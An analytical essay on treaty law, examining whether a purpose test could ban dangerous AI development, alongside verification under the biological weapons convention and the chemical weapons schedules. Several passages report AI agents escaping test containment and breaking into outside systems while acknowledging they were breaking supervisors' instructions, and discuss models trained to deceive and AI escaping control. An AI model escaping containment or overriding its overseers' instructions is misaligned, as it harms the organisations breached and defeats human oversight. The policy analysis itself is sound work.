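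The convention has no independent body that can settle such disputes. A state may complain to the United Nations Security Council, whose five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia complained in 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine said the laboratories served public health. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while three members voted against and ten abstained. The request failed, and other states received no inspectors' report on the laboratories.

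### The attempt to add inspections

In 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty, and the talks ran from 1995 to 2001. The draft that the chair presented in March 2001 would have required states to declare biodefence programmes, maximum-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain work with listed agents. A new organisation would have visited declared sites and investigated suspected breaches.

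The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch a determined cheat, because a state could hide its weapons work at an undeclared site or pass it off as medicine. It also feared that visits could expose American biodefence secrets and drug companies' methods, and that the protocol would weaken controls on exports of dangerous materials. Wasil and colleagues also cite the concern about proprietary information.

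The first objection is partly right, because an inspector who finds a tank of harmless bacteria cannot tell what the owner will grow in it next month. But inspections can make cheating harder, even if they cannot make it impossible. A state would have to keep its records consistent, prepare its staff for questions and move suspicious work elsewhere, and each step could create evidence. The danger to commercial secrets depends more on the rules for access, such as whether a company may cover equipment that is irrelevant to the inspection.

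The New York Times published its report six weeks after the rejection. The disclosures gave critics reason to suspect that the United States also wanted to protect its secret projects from scrutiny. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year.

### Whether a list would narrow the ban

The negotiators had already argued about how a list would affect Article I. The 1994 mandate allowed them to consider definitions, lists of agents and threshold quantities where particular measures needed them. Russia wanted agreed definitions and thresholds so that inspectors would have objective criteria. Western governments feared that these would narrow an open-ended prohibition to a ban on specific quantities of specific agents.

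The fear has a legal basis, because courts often infer that a law that names some items leaves out the others. A government accused over an unlisted germ could argue that the members had considered which agents were dangerous and decided not to list that one. A government could also choose an unlisted germ on purpose, or modify a listed one until the name no longer fitted. Officials and companies might stop checking anything that was not on the list, even if lawyers knew that the ban was wider.

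Supporters of lists reply that a list can serve inspection without defining the prohibition, as the chemical schedules do. The protocol could list agents that must be declared and state that Article I still covers everything else. Two existing lists of biological agents have not changed what Article I prohibits. The Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, lists germs that need an export licence, and the United States lists agents that laboratories must register.

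This reply answers the legal objection if the drafters write the separation into the text, but careless officials may still treat the list as complete. Threshold quantities carry more of this risk than names do. If the rules required a declaration for any stock above 5 kilograms, a laboratory with 4 kilograms and no peaceful use for them would still be breaking Article I, but its director could easily mistake the threshold for an allowance. The drafters would need to state in the inspection rules that a stock too small to declare may still be illegal.

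### The negotiations up to late 2026

Formal talks on verification did not resume for two decades. In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference set up a working group to develop measures to strengthen the convention, "including possible legally-binding measures". The group's mandate, quoted in its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), covers compliance and verification along with six other subjects, requires consensus, and leaves the old Ad Hoc Group's mandate formally in place.

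The group missed its preferred deadline. Its December 2025 session closed without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and the chair called another session for February 2026. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, some of it only in informal meetings. That figure overstates how close they were to a final report, because each agreed paragraph depends on agreement on the whole report and the remaining disputes were among the hardest.

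The August session returned to agents and quantities in its discussion of verification. The Netherlands proposed that a future working group discuss prohibited activities, then agents and toxins "including quantities", and then equipment and means of delivery. A United Nations automatic transcript shows that the delegates accepted this compromise, which follows the structure of Article I. It lets experts discuss lists and thresholds without committing the treaty to either. Earlier in the week, the United States had questioned references to legally binding measures.

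The draft also provides for a scientific advisory mechanism, with a review group that would report to members every year. The mechanism could help members keep their understanding of Article I up to date between review conferences, but it would not conduct inspections. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates remained divided over how far states may restrict exports of biological materials and equipment.

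Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned the August session that the process risked "imploding" without an agreement. The group had five negotiating days left, scheduled for 7–11 December 2026 according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The group's report is due at the next review conference in 2027. If the members adopt the text on verification, they will have agreed to more talks on verification, and the convention will still have no inspectors.

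## Whether a purpose test can define prohibited AI development

A rule based on purpose, like those in the chemical and biological conventions, would work against people who want to use AI to do harm. It would work much less well against a developer who means no harm but loses control of a system, which is the case that most worries supporters of a ban. Drafters could extend the purpose test to cover that developer in four main ways, each of which has a weakness.

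### Misuse

The Chemical Weapons Convention already forbids a group from making a new nerve agent that it designed with an AI model, because Article II covers toxic chemicals regardless of how they are produced. The Biological Weapons Convention covers a virus designed with AI in the same way. Neither treaty needs to define AI, since the choice of tool doesn't affect whether the product is a weapon. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001 similarly requires its members to punish people who intentionally break into computer systems without the right to do so, whether or not they use an AI model.

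*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that threats from AI depend far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can reach and which decisions people let it shape. If this is right, a rule about users' purposes would cover most of the danger. But it would not cover a company that releases a model without knowing what someone will do with it. Because the company does not share that user's purpose, the rule would not treat it as making a weapon, even if its model supplied the crucial help.

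*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) proposes a definition of "AI weaponization" that would cover such a model. The definition requires either the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm or an "objective immediate capability" to cause harm, whatever the developer intended. The intent test separates a terrorist from a toxicologist who studies the same poisons. Gupta and Reddie added the capability test because intent is hard to prove and not enough for prevention. A model meets the capability test if it is dangerous as it stands or after a trivial change, so a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets does not meet it. Even for misuse, then, a purpose rule can identify the offender but gives a regulator little help in deciding which models to watch.

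### Why a purpose test misses loss of control

The main objection to a purpose test for loss of control has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A purpose test forbids work only if someone does it for a forbidden purpose.
2. A developer who loses control of an AI system was working for a permitted purpose, such as research or trade.
3. A purpose test therefore does not forbid that developer's work.

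The general purpose criterion is broader than a ban on hostile intent, but the objection still holds, because a company that trains a model to sell it or to find new drugs has a purpose that the chemical treaty's list would permit.

Events in 2026 support the second premise. During a safety exercise, OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents were looking for answers that would complete their assignment, and they acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models got from test environments into the real systems of outside organisations, and that Meta disclosed one. None of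 these systems was superintelligent, but the break-ins happened while the companies were testing their models, which is about as protective a purpose as a developer can have.

One reply is that the law should consider the system's purpose instead of the developer's. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argued in the online magazine Persuasion that superintelligent systems would be agents pursuing their own objectives, not tools. But nobody can yet read those objectives reliably. A model's behaviour emerges from training and its workings are largely opaque, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the paper accompanying MIRI's November 2025 revision of its draft treaty. An inspector might question a factory manager about his purpose but would have no comparable way to examine a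 model's.

Some developers know the danger and go ahead. They may be reckless, but catastrophe is not their purpose, so replying that they can't claim innocence doesn't bring them under a purpose test. English courts allow a jury to find that a defendant intended a result if he knew it was virtually certain. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, which is far from virtual certainty.

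### Making superintelligence the forbidden purpose

A drafter can forbid the aim of creating superintelligence, whatever the developer hopes to do with it. Article I of MIRI's draft, for example, forbids states to "seek to develop" ASI. Clause 7 of ControlAI's British bill makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop an ASI system or to facilitate its development. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

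Some companies would find it hard to deny today that they aim to build superintelligence. Miotti quotes Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, describing it as "a superintelligence research company". But Altman could say so because the aim was legal. After a ban, a company could run the same training and call the product an office assistant or a scientific tool. Internal documents and witnesses might expose a company that lied about its aim, as defectors exposed the Soviet germ programme. Such evidence would not help if the company had described its aim sincerely. It may want only a better assistant, keep improving it, and arrive at superintelligence unintentionally.

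Scher and colleagues illustrate this weakness with the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness in combat. That wording does not stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. Scher and colleagues wanted their own treaty to prevent accidental ASI, so its Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it. In the 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where a rule against aiming for the cliff would not keep the driver from going over it.

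The legal definition of ASI also makes a developer's purpose harder to prove. Clause 3 of the British bill defines ASI as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Hardly any company would describe its product that way. A director could admit to building "superintelligence", meaning a system that excels at science, and deny intending to build one that could defeat the army. The prosecution would argue that a system with the first ability would also have the second, and the court would have to decide whether the director understood that.

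ControlAI reduces the problem by treating some more immediate goals as facilitating ASI. Under clause 7(2), these include work designed to produce a material improvement in a "precursor skill", such as the ability to attack computer systems or manipulate people independently. A prosecutor could then prove what the company trained the model to do, without having to prove that the company wanted to build ASI. However, the offence also covers companies that don't want to build ASI, including some that only want to sell better security software.

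The summary of the American bill by Sanders and Casar defines ASI by what a system can do and doesn't mention purpose. But it does include penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban. Courts normally require proof of intent for an attempt, so American prosecutors could face the same argument about what a company was trying to build.

### Comparing the training with the declared use

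An AI treaty could copy the types-and-quantities test by requiring developers to declare a model's purpose and requiring that its training fit that purpose. The type would be the training data, training methods and rewarded behaviour, and the quantity would be the amount of computation.

A purpose test could work well for a narrow use. A company that says it is building a model to read chest X-rays should need medical images and a modest number of chips. If inspectors found that the company was using thousands of chips to train the model on computer code and reward it for working alone for days, they could reject the explanation.

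The revised MIRI draft would give inspectors much of the evidence they need. Before a training run of reportable size, a state would have to provide the training code, supervised access to all the data, and an estimate of the total computation. The run could no longer go ahead just because the agency had not objected. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve it in writing, and they would also check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list.

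The comparison fails for general-purpose models, which matter most here. A waterworks can use only so much chlorine, so a surplus is suspicious. A company selling a general assistant can almost always claim that more training will make it better at law, programming or customer service, and the claim will often be true. No amount of training therefore obviously exceeds the commercial need. Scher also observes that more powerful AI is directly correlated with more dangerous AI, which means that the developer's best commercial argument for a larger run, greater capability, is also the reason to worry about it.

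The amount of computation that fits a given use also keeps changing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer would need about one twenty-seventh of the original amount after three years. An inspector using an old table of these amounts would accept a run many times larger than the declared task required.

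The type of training can reveal a developer's purpose even when the amount does not. Gupta and Reddie describe Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training a model to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Such a model needs little computing power, but its training data make a civilian purpose hard to believe. General-purpose training data seldom reveal as much, because they include chemistry, software and psychology whether the developer wants to build a tutor or a superintelligence.

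A treaty could solve this by refusing to accept "general use" as a declared purpose. The types-and-quantities test would then be effective again, but developers could no longer build new general assistants large enough to require a declaration. Governments would have to decide separately whether they want that result.

### Punishing recklessness

Criminal law often punishes people for the risks they take as well as for the results they intend. Someone who races a car through a crowded street is reckless even if they don't want to hit anyone. Clause 7 of the British bill applies this idea to AI by making it an offence to act "with reckless disregard to the risk" of developing ASI or facilitating its development. A person can commit this offence even if nobody succeeds in building ASI.

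Under Clause 8, there must have been a substantial risk that the activities could develop ASI or facilitate its development. The accused must also have failed to give that risk due consideration, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

ControlAI makes both substantial risk and recklessness easier to prove. The court must presume a substantial risk if the work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. A breach of safety rules made by ministers under clause 13 establishes recklessness if it was materially connected with the risk, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The court must also consider how foreseeable the risk was and whether the accused ignored warnings or test results.

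This answers the objection better than banning the aim of creating ASI does, because it covers a developer who wanted neither harm nor superintelligence. The incidents of 2026 would make it harder for later developers to claim that an escape was unforeseeable. But clause 8 concerns the risk of developing ASI, and an escape may show only poor containment. A prosecutor would also need evidence of how capable the system was.

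The "reasonable person" standard is the weak point. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A jury would have to decide what a reasonable developer does when the profession is this divided. If all the leading companies take the same risk, each can cite the others as evidence that taking it is reasonable.

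Under clause 7(3), intended benefits are no defence to the intentional offence, but the clause does not cover the recklessness offence. A developer charged with recklessness could still argue that a reasonable person would accept a small risk of ASI for the sake of a cure for cancer. ControlAI could extend the exclusion to both offences, but the court would then have to judge whether a risk was reasonable without considering what the developer hoped to gain from it. This would be difficult because people usually judge a risk by weighing it against the possible benefits.

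Evidence of recklessness may also come late. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so the presumption about improved skills will often apply only once the model exists. The safety rules under clause 13 are more useful for prevention because they must cover measures such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, which an inspector can check before training starts.

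### Presuming the purpose

MIRI's draft removes the need to prove a developer's aim. Under Article II, the parties must assume that AI development has "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" if it breaks the limits in Article IV and the treaty's technical body has not explicitly authorised it. This is a legal presumption, meaning that the aim counts as proved once the breach and the lack of authorisation are shown. Most of the limits concern the amount of computation used in training.

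Article IV already bans training above those limits, but the presumption affects how states may respond to a breach. Article XII, in the earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It website, lets a state take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone is conducting activities "aimed at" ASI in breach of the treaty. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack and military strikes on AI hardware. The presumption could let a government attack on proof of an unauthorised run above the limit, without separate evidence that the run was aimed at ASI.

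The presumption is poor evidence of what people intend. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded their main training limit by mid-2025, and it is implausible that every developer of those models was trying to build superintelligence. The treaty would apply the same presumption to a university that slightly overshot the limit because it miscounted its computation as to a secret military project.

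It seems fair to make the developer produce evidence of an innocent purpose, because it has the records that explain the work, while foreign governments might have only satellite photographs and intercepted messages. The limits would also be public, and a developer with an innocent purpose could ask for permission first. This argument is weaker if permission depends on politics. In the revised draft, the United States and China are the only initial members of the Executive Council, each can veto the technical body's decisions, and inspectors from either country can withhold approval for a run. If a third country were refused permission, it might suspect that the reasons were commercial.

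The fairness argument also depends on the developer being able to rebut the presumption, but Article II does not provide for rebuttal. Under the dispute procedure in Article XI, an accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, but no provision cancels the presumption if the explanation is convincing. Other safeguards apply to the use of force. Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The Executive Council reviews them, but its review may come too late to protect people working in the targeted building.

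National courts would probably require more. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that criminal law may use presumptions, but required states to keep them within reasonable limits that respect the rights of the defence. The British bill partly meets this standard. Contrary evidence can rebut its presumption about safety rules, but the bill does not state whether the accused may rebut the one about improved skills. Clause 22 gives individuals a separate defence if they prove that they did not intend to take part in the forbidden activity, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. This would be difficult for a senior engineer, who can hardly claim ignorance of the project.

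Letting developers rebut the presumption brings back the original problem. A developer might prove beyond doubt that an oversized run was meant to produce a medical model, but the run would be just as dangerous if the model turned out to be uncontrollable. A presumption that nobody can rebut is a ban on training above a numerical limit, which drafters could write without mentioning purpose. The sensible solution is to keep unauthorised training above the limit illegal whatever its purpose, but to let evidence of an innocent purpose reduce the punishment and count against the use of force.

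### What the permitted purposes would be

A general purpose criterion for AI would need a list of permitted purposes, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the list included "other peaceful purposes", as the convention's does, the ban would exempt nearly every AI company, even though a company with a peaceful purpose could still lose control of a system.

The permitted purposes would therefore have to be narrower. Article VIII of the revised MIRI draft encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, provided that it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The list of applications concerns purpose, but the proviso concerns what the research produces. It would exclude a drug-discovery project that made models better at reasoning in general, even if the project's purpose was medical.

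Safety research and national defence are the hardest candidates for the list. Both resemble the protective purposes that the weapons conventions allow.

### Safety research

An AI laboratory might train a model to deceive people so that researchers can learn to detect deception, much as a defence laboratory keeps nerve agent to test antidotes. The comparison is fair when the model is weak, because the researchers are creating a limited danger to protect against a greater one.

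A protective purpose becomes a less convincing justification for building a model as the model grows more powerful. A few grams of nerve agent are much less dangerous than a tonne, but limiting the quantity would not make superintelligence safe in the same way, since a single system could be enough for a catastrophe. Protective research can also help the people it is meant to guard against, as the disputes over American biodefence showed. In AI, protective research may also improve the product, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is easier to supervise and to sell.

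An open-ended exemption would also cover some of the work that supporters of a ban most want to stop. Scher and colleagues describe plans to have advanced AI systems research how to control still more advanced ones. This was the goal of OpenAI's former Superalignment team and is a focus of one of Anthropic's research teams. A company following such a plan could honestly say that it was building a very powerful model for safety research. Scher and colleagues object that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, while more capable ones are more likely to escape control.

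MIRI's draft exempts safety evaluations, even those above the training limit, but only with permission in advance. This is stricter than the protective exemption in the weapons conventions, under which a state decides for itself that its research is protective and may have to defend that decision later. The stricter rule is justified if a mistake could be irreversible.

The British bill has no exemption for safety research. Testing an existing model's skills would not normally be an offence, because a test does not improve the model. Training a model to deceive people could be an offence, since independent manipulation is a precursor skill. When a court decides whether someone was reckless, clause 8 requires it to disregard extra precautions meant to manage the risks of ASI rather than prevent its development. Good containment would therefore not help a defendant avoid conviction, although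 the court would have to consider it in sentencing. This is consistent with the bill's aim, but it could discourage research that a ban would need, such as detecting deception in models already in use. A licence for such experiments, with limits on the model's size and its access to outside networks, would be better than either a blanket exemption or none. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise, so a licence should depend on containment as well as purpose.

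### National defence

An AI treaty could let armies use AI to plan supplies or maintain aircraft, as the chemical treaty lets them hold poisonous rocket fuel. It could also let them build the counterparts of gas masks, which are defences against hostile AI such as more secure networks and intrusion detection.

A government might want to go further and build its own superintelligence in case an enemy did so first. The weapons conventions do not support this, since their protective exemptions do not cover an arsenal built to match an enemy's. Scher adds that superintelligence would be a bad deterrent because a system that nobody controlled would kill its builder too. That argument will persuade only governments that expect to lose control. Scher and colleagues accept that a superintelligence under its owner's control might bring unrivalled military power, and a government that thought it could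 build one would have a strong motive to call its project defensive.

Neither draft contains a general exemption for defence. In Britain an Act does not normally bind the Crown, which includes government departments and the armed forces, unless Parliament provides for it. Clauses 11 and 16 of the British bill bind the Crown to the ban on ASI and the restrictions on its precursors. A military agency that trained a model to attack enemy networks on its own could therefore commit an offence, even if the agency had no interest in superintelligence. Ministers may find that hard to accept, and the obvious amendment would be a narrow exemption for military cyber work. But that exemption would let the state develop one of the skills that the bill treats as a sign of approaching ASI.

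MIRI's draft treaty makes a smaller concession on inspection. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies will not want foreign monitors in their data centres, so the treaty would allow less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, provided inspectors could still establish that nobody was using the chips for dangerous AI work. They acknowledge that treating sites differently could weaken the agreement if countries thought it unfair. A government would also be most likely to hide a forbidden project in a military data centre, so each concession to secrecy there would make other states less willing to accept "defence" as a permitted purpose.

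## How the chemical schedules work and how they are revised

The Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose rule gives inspectors little help in choosing which factories to visit, so they rely mainly on the three schedules in the treaty's Annex on Chemicals. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states above the lists that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

### The criteria for each schedule

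The annex includes guidelines for members to weigh when placing chemicals on the schedules. A chemical does not have to meet every guideline.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals, such as sarin and ricin, that have hardly any use except as weapons. When deciding whether to list a chemical, members consider whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, and whether it has "little or no use" for permitted purposes. Other signs of high risk also count: the chemical may closely resemble an agent already on the schedule, be poisonous enough to serve as a weapon, or be a precursor that becomes a Schedule 1 agent in the final stage of production.

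Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Many are precursors, such as thiodiglycol, which is a solvent for inks and dyes and also a precursor of mustard gas.

Schedule 3 lists chemicals that have been used as weapons, or could be used to make them, but that industry may produce in large quantities. It has 17 entries, according to the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025). One is phosgene, which killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics and pesticides.

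The schedules balance a chemical's danger against its usefulness. Phosgene has done more harm in war than several chemicals on Schedule 1, but it is on Schedule 3 because strict controls would disrupt a large industry. The guidelines give no figures for toxicity. Under them, a Schedule 1 chemical has properties that "would" enable its use as a weapon, while the wording is "could" for Schedule 2 and "might" for Schedule 3.

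### Limits, declarations and inspections

Only Schedule 1 chemicals have a fixed limit on quantity. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It may use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, whereas the treaty's general list of permitted purposes also includes industry, agriculture and law enforcement. The types-and-quantities test still applies below the limit, so a state with a permitted use for only 50 grams may not keep 900 kilograms.

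Most Schedule 1 production must take place at a single small facility in each country, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work, and approved research or medical facilities may make up to 10 kilograms a year each. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to declare anything or admit routine inspectors. This exemption does not cover protective work, perhaps because a defence laboratory is the most likely place to hide a weapons project.

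Schedule 2 sets no maximum quantity, but companies that make, process or consume more than a threshold amount must report it through their government. Inspections start at ten times the declaration threshold, according to the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025), so many smaller users file reports but are never inspected. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and may stay for 96 hours, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. They check that the plant has not diverted its chemicals and is not secretly making anything on Schedule 1.

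Inspections under Schedule 3 are lighter. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* provides for 120 hours' notice and a 24-hour visit, and inspectors may see records only if the host state agrees that this would help. Plant declarations cover only production, so buying thousands of tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and turning it into something else does not require a company to declare its plant.

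The treaty also covers factories that make unlisted organic chemicals. The UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) attributes this to their "versatile production capabilities". A plant that makes pesticides or medicines may have the equipment to make a nerve agent. The treaty's term for these chemicals is "discrete organic chemical", which means any identifiable carbon compound except carbon oxides, carbon sulfides and metal carbonates. The Parliament of Canada reproduces the term in a schedule to its legislation. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) added a flowchart for identifying such chemicals, which suggests that companies find the term hard to apply.

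The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* sets a lower declaration threshold for compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur, so a plant that already handles these elements could switch to making weapons more easily. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

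The table lists the main thresholds. All the figures are per calendar year, except the limit on how much a state may hold at any one time.

| Category | Ceiling | Declaration required | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 1 tonne held by a state, and 1 tonne acquired in a year | All permitted production, except under 100 g at a research or medical laboratory | All declared facilities |
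| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | None | Above 1 kg | Above 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | None | Above 100 kg | Above 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: precursors | None | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | None | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | None | Above 200 tonnes in total at a site | Above 200 tonnes in total at a site |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | None | Above 30 tonnes of one chemical at a plant | Above 200 tonnes of one chemical at a plant |

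A site that passes an inspection threshold can be inspected, but may not be. For Schedule 3 sites and makers of unlisted organic chemicals, the OPCW selects sites at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each site. The combined number of these inspections in a country each year may not exceed three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive eight inspections a year, while a country with 1,000 can receive only 20, or one per site every 50 years on average.

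### Entries that cover a family of molecules

Many entries in the schedules describe a chemical structure and let parts of it vary, because a slightly altered nerve agent would not have to be declared if the schedules listed only individual molecules.

The first entry on Schedule 1 covers sarin, soman and related chemicals, all of which have a phosphorus atom bonded to a fluorine atom. The phosphorus also carries two carbon groups. One is attached directly and can be any of four named groups. The other is attached through an oxygen atom and can contain up to ten carbon atoms. Under the annex's rule for such entries, every possible combination counts as listed unless the entry explicitly exempts it.

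One to ten carbon atoms can form 879 different open-chain groups of this type. With four choices for the other group, the entry covers 3,516 molecules, not counting those that contain rings. Most of them have probably never been made.

Some Schedule 2 entries are even broader. NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* explains that one of them depends on a single bond between carbon and phosphorus, "irrespective of" the structure of the rest of the molecule. No one could list all the chemicals it covers.

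Family entries make the schedules harder to evade but also harder to use. A customs officer sees a name on an invoice, which may be a brand name, and sometimes a registry number or tariff code. The OPCW publishes a handbook to help identify scheduled chemicals, and the 2024 edition lists 2,236 that members had declared by the end of 2023, according to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*. That is fewer than the sarin entry alone covers, so a chemical missing from the handbook may still be on a schedule.

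Software that searches for names or numbers has the same weakness. A reliable program would have to read the molecule's structure, find the core that the entry describes, and check that each attached group is within the range the entry covers. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* describes a proposed tool of this kind, with a database of chemical families and an interface that non-chemists could use. No single tool could do this when the centre published the article. Costanzi Research's *Amendment to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention* provides part of what is needed, a table of the newest entries with their structures in a format that chemistry software can read.

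### The simplified amendment procedure

An ordinary amendment to the Convention, which any one state can block, also requires a special conference and ratification by every state that voted for it. Lists of chemicals need more frequent revision than that would allow, so Article XV provides a quicker procedure for administrative and technical changes to the annexes, and requires members to use it for every change to the Annex on Chemicals. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XV* sets out the steps:

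1. A member sends its proposal and supporting information to the OPCW's Director-General, who promptly passes them to all members and to the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states.
2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General evaluates its possible consequences for the treaty and informs the members.
3. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council recommends adoption or rejection and explains why. Members must acknowledge receipt within 10 days.
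4. Members then have 90 days to object. If the Council has recommended adoption and nobody objects, the change is approved.
5. If any member objects, the full Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session.
6. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members of the approval, unless the Council recommends or the Conference chooses another period.

An unopposed change can therefore take effect in about a year. A state that says nothing is treated as agreeing, so members can't block a change through neglect. A single objection delays the change but doesn't defeat it. The Conference must then decide the proposal as a matter of substance, first seeking consensus and, if that fails, voting, with a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting needed to pass it.

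Members cannot use this procedure to rewrite Article II, so they can adjust the lists without reopening the argument about what the treaty bans.

The procedure had at least one modest success before the Novichok case. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1, is useful in medical diagnosis, but states had to give 30 days' notice before sending any amount of it abroad. In 1999 members added a paragraph that waives the waiting period for medical or diagnostic shipments of 5 milligrams or less.

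### Novichok agents before and after Salisbury

Novichok is a collective name for several families of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed from the 1970s. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov exposed the programme in the Russian press in 1992. He first published the structures in a 2009 book, according to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020). Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not ask to include them in the treaty, because they feared revealing their intelligence sources and drawing other states' attention to a new kind of poison. Russia has consistently denied researching or producing the agents.

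The governments' second fear reflects a drawback of any public list of weapons, since members have to publish a secret agent's structure to add it to a schedule. Leaving Novichoks off the schedules in 1993 avoided this disclosure without making the agents legal.

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be involved, which Russia denied. OPCW-designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. In late June two residents of nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing a Novichok nerve agent. One of them, Dawn Sturgess, sprayed the contents on her wrists and died.

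Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two large Novichok families to Schedule 1 on 25 October 2018. Russia made a rival five-part proposal on 30 November. Two parts covered smaller portions of the families in the Western proposal, and a third covered a single additional Novichok. The fourth covered carbamates, a class of nerve agents chemically unrelated to Novichoks that the United States had studied during the Cold War. The fifth covered a group of chemicals that some sources had described as alternative structures for Novichoks.

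The Council endorsed the three countries' proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019. In February it declined to endorse Russia's proposal because members disagreed about whether the chemicals in its fifth part met the guidelines for Schedule 1. Russia objected to the three countries' proposal in April, within the 90 days allowed, which sent both proposals to the Conference. Russia asked the three countries to merge the texts, but they refused. The OPCW's staff had also concluded that the fifth part did not meet the criteria, and Russia dropped it in September. The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019.

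The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, more than two years after the Salisbury attack. Without Russia's objection, the first proposal would probably have taken effect in October 2019, roughly eight months earlier. If the schedules had defined what counts as a chemical weapon, Novichoks would have remained legal until June 2020, and a state accused of using them could have prolonged the delay.

The new annex entries identify Novichok agents by their structure, which avoids arguments about whether a particular chemical belongs to a Soviet programme that Russia says never existed. Kelle (2022) points out in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the word "novichok" does not appear in the amended annex.

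Costanzi and Koblentz call the adoption by consensus a victory for diplomacy. Kelle is more cautious and asks whether the consensus only masked deeper disputes about compliance. His caution seems justified, because agreement on the structures did not settle who had used them. In August 2020, two months after the amendment took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok.

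### What the listing changed

A Novichok held for killing people was a chemical weapon even before the schedules listed it, but press coverage often treats the schedules as the ban itself. *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019), for example, reported that the Council had agreed to expand "the list of banned chemicals". Before that expansion, Article III already required members to declare any chemical weapons they held, and any laboratory they had used since 1946 primarily to develop such weapons. Britain relied on this requirement in March 2018 when it complained that Russia had failed for years to declare programmes dating from the 1970s.

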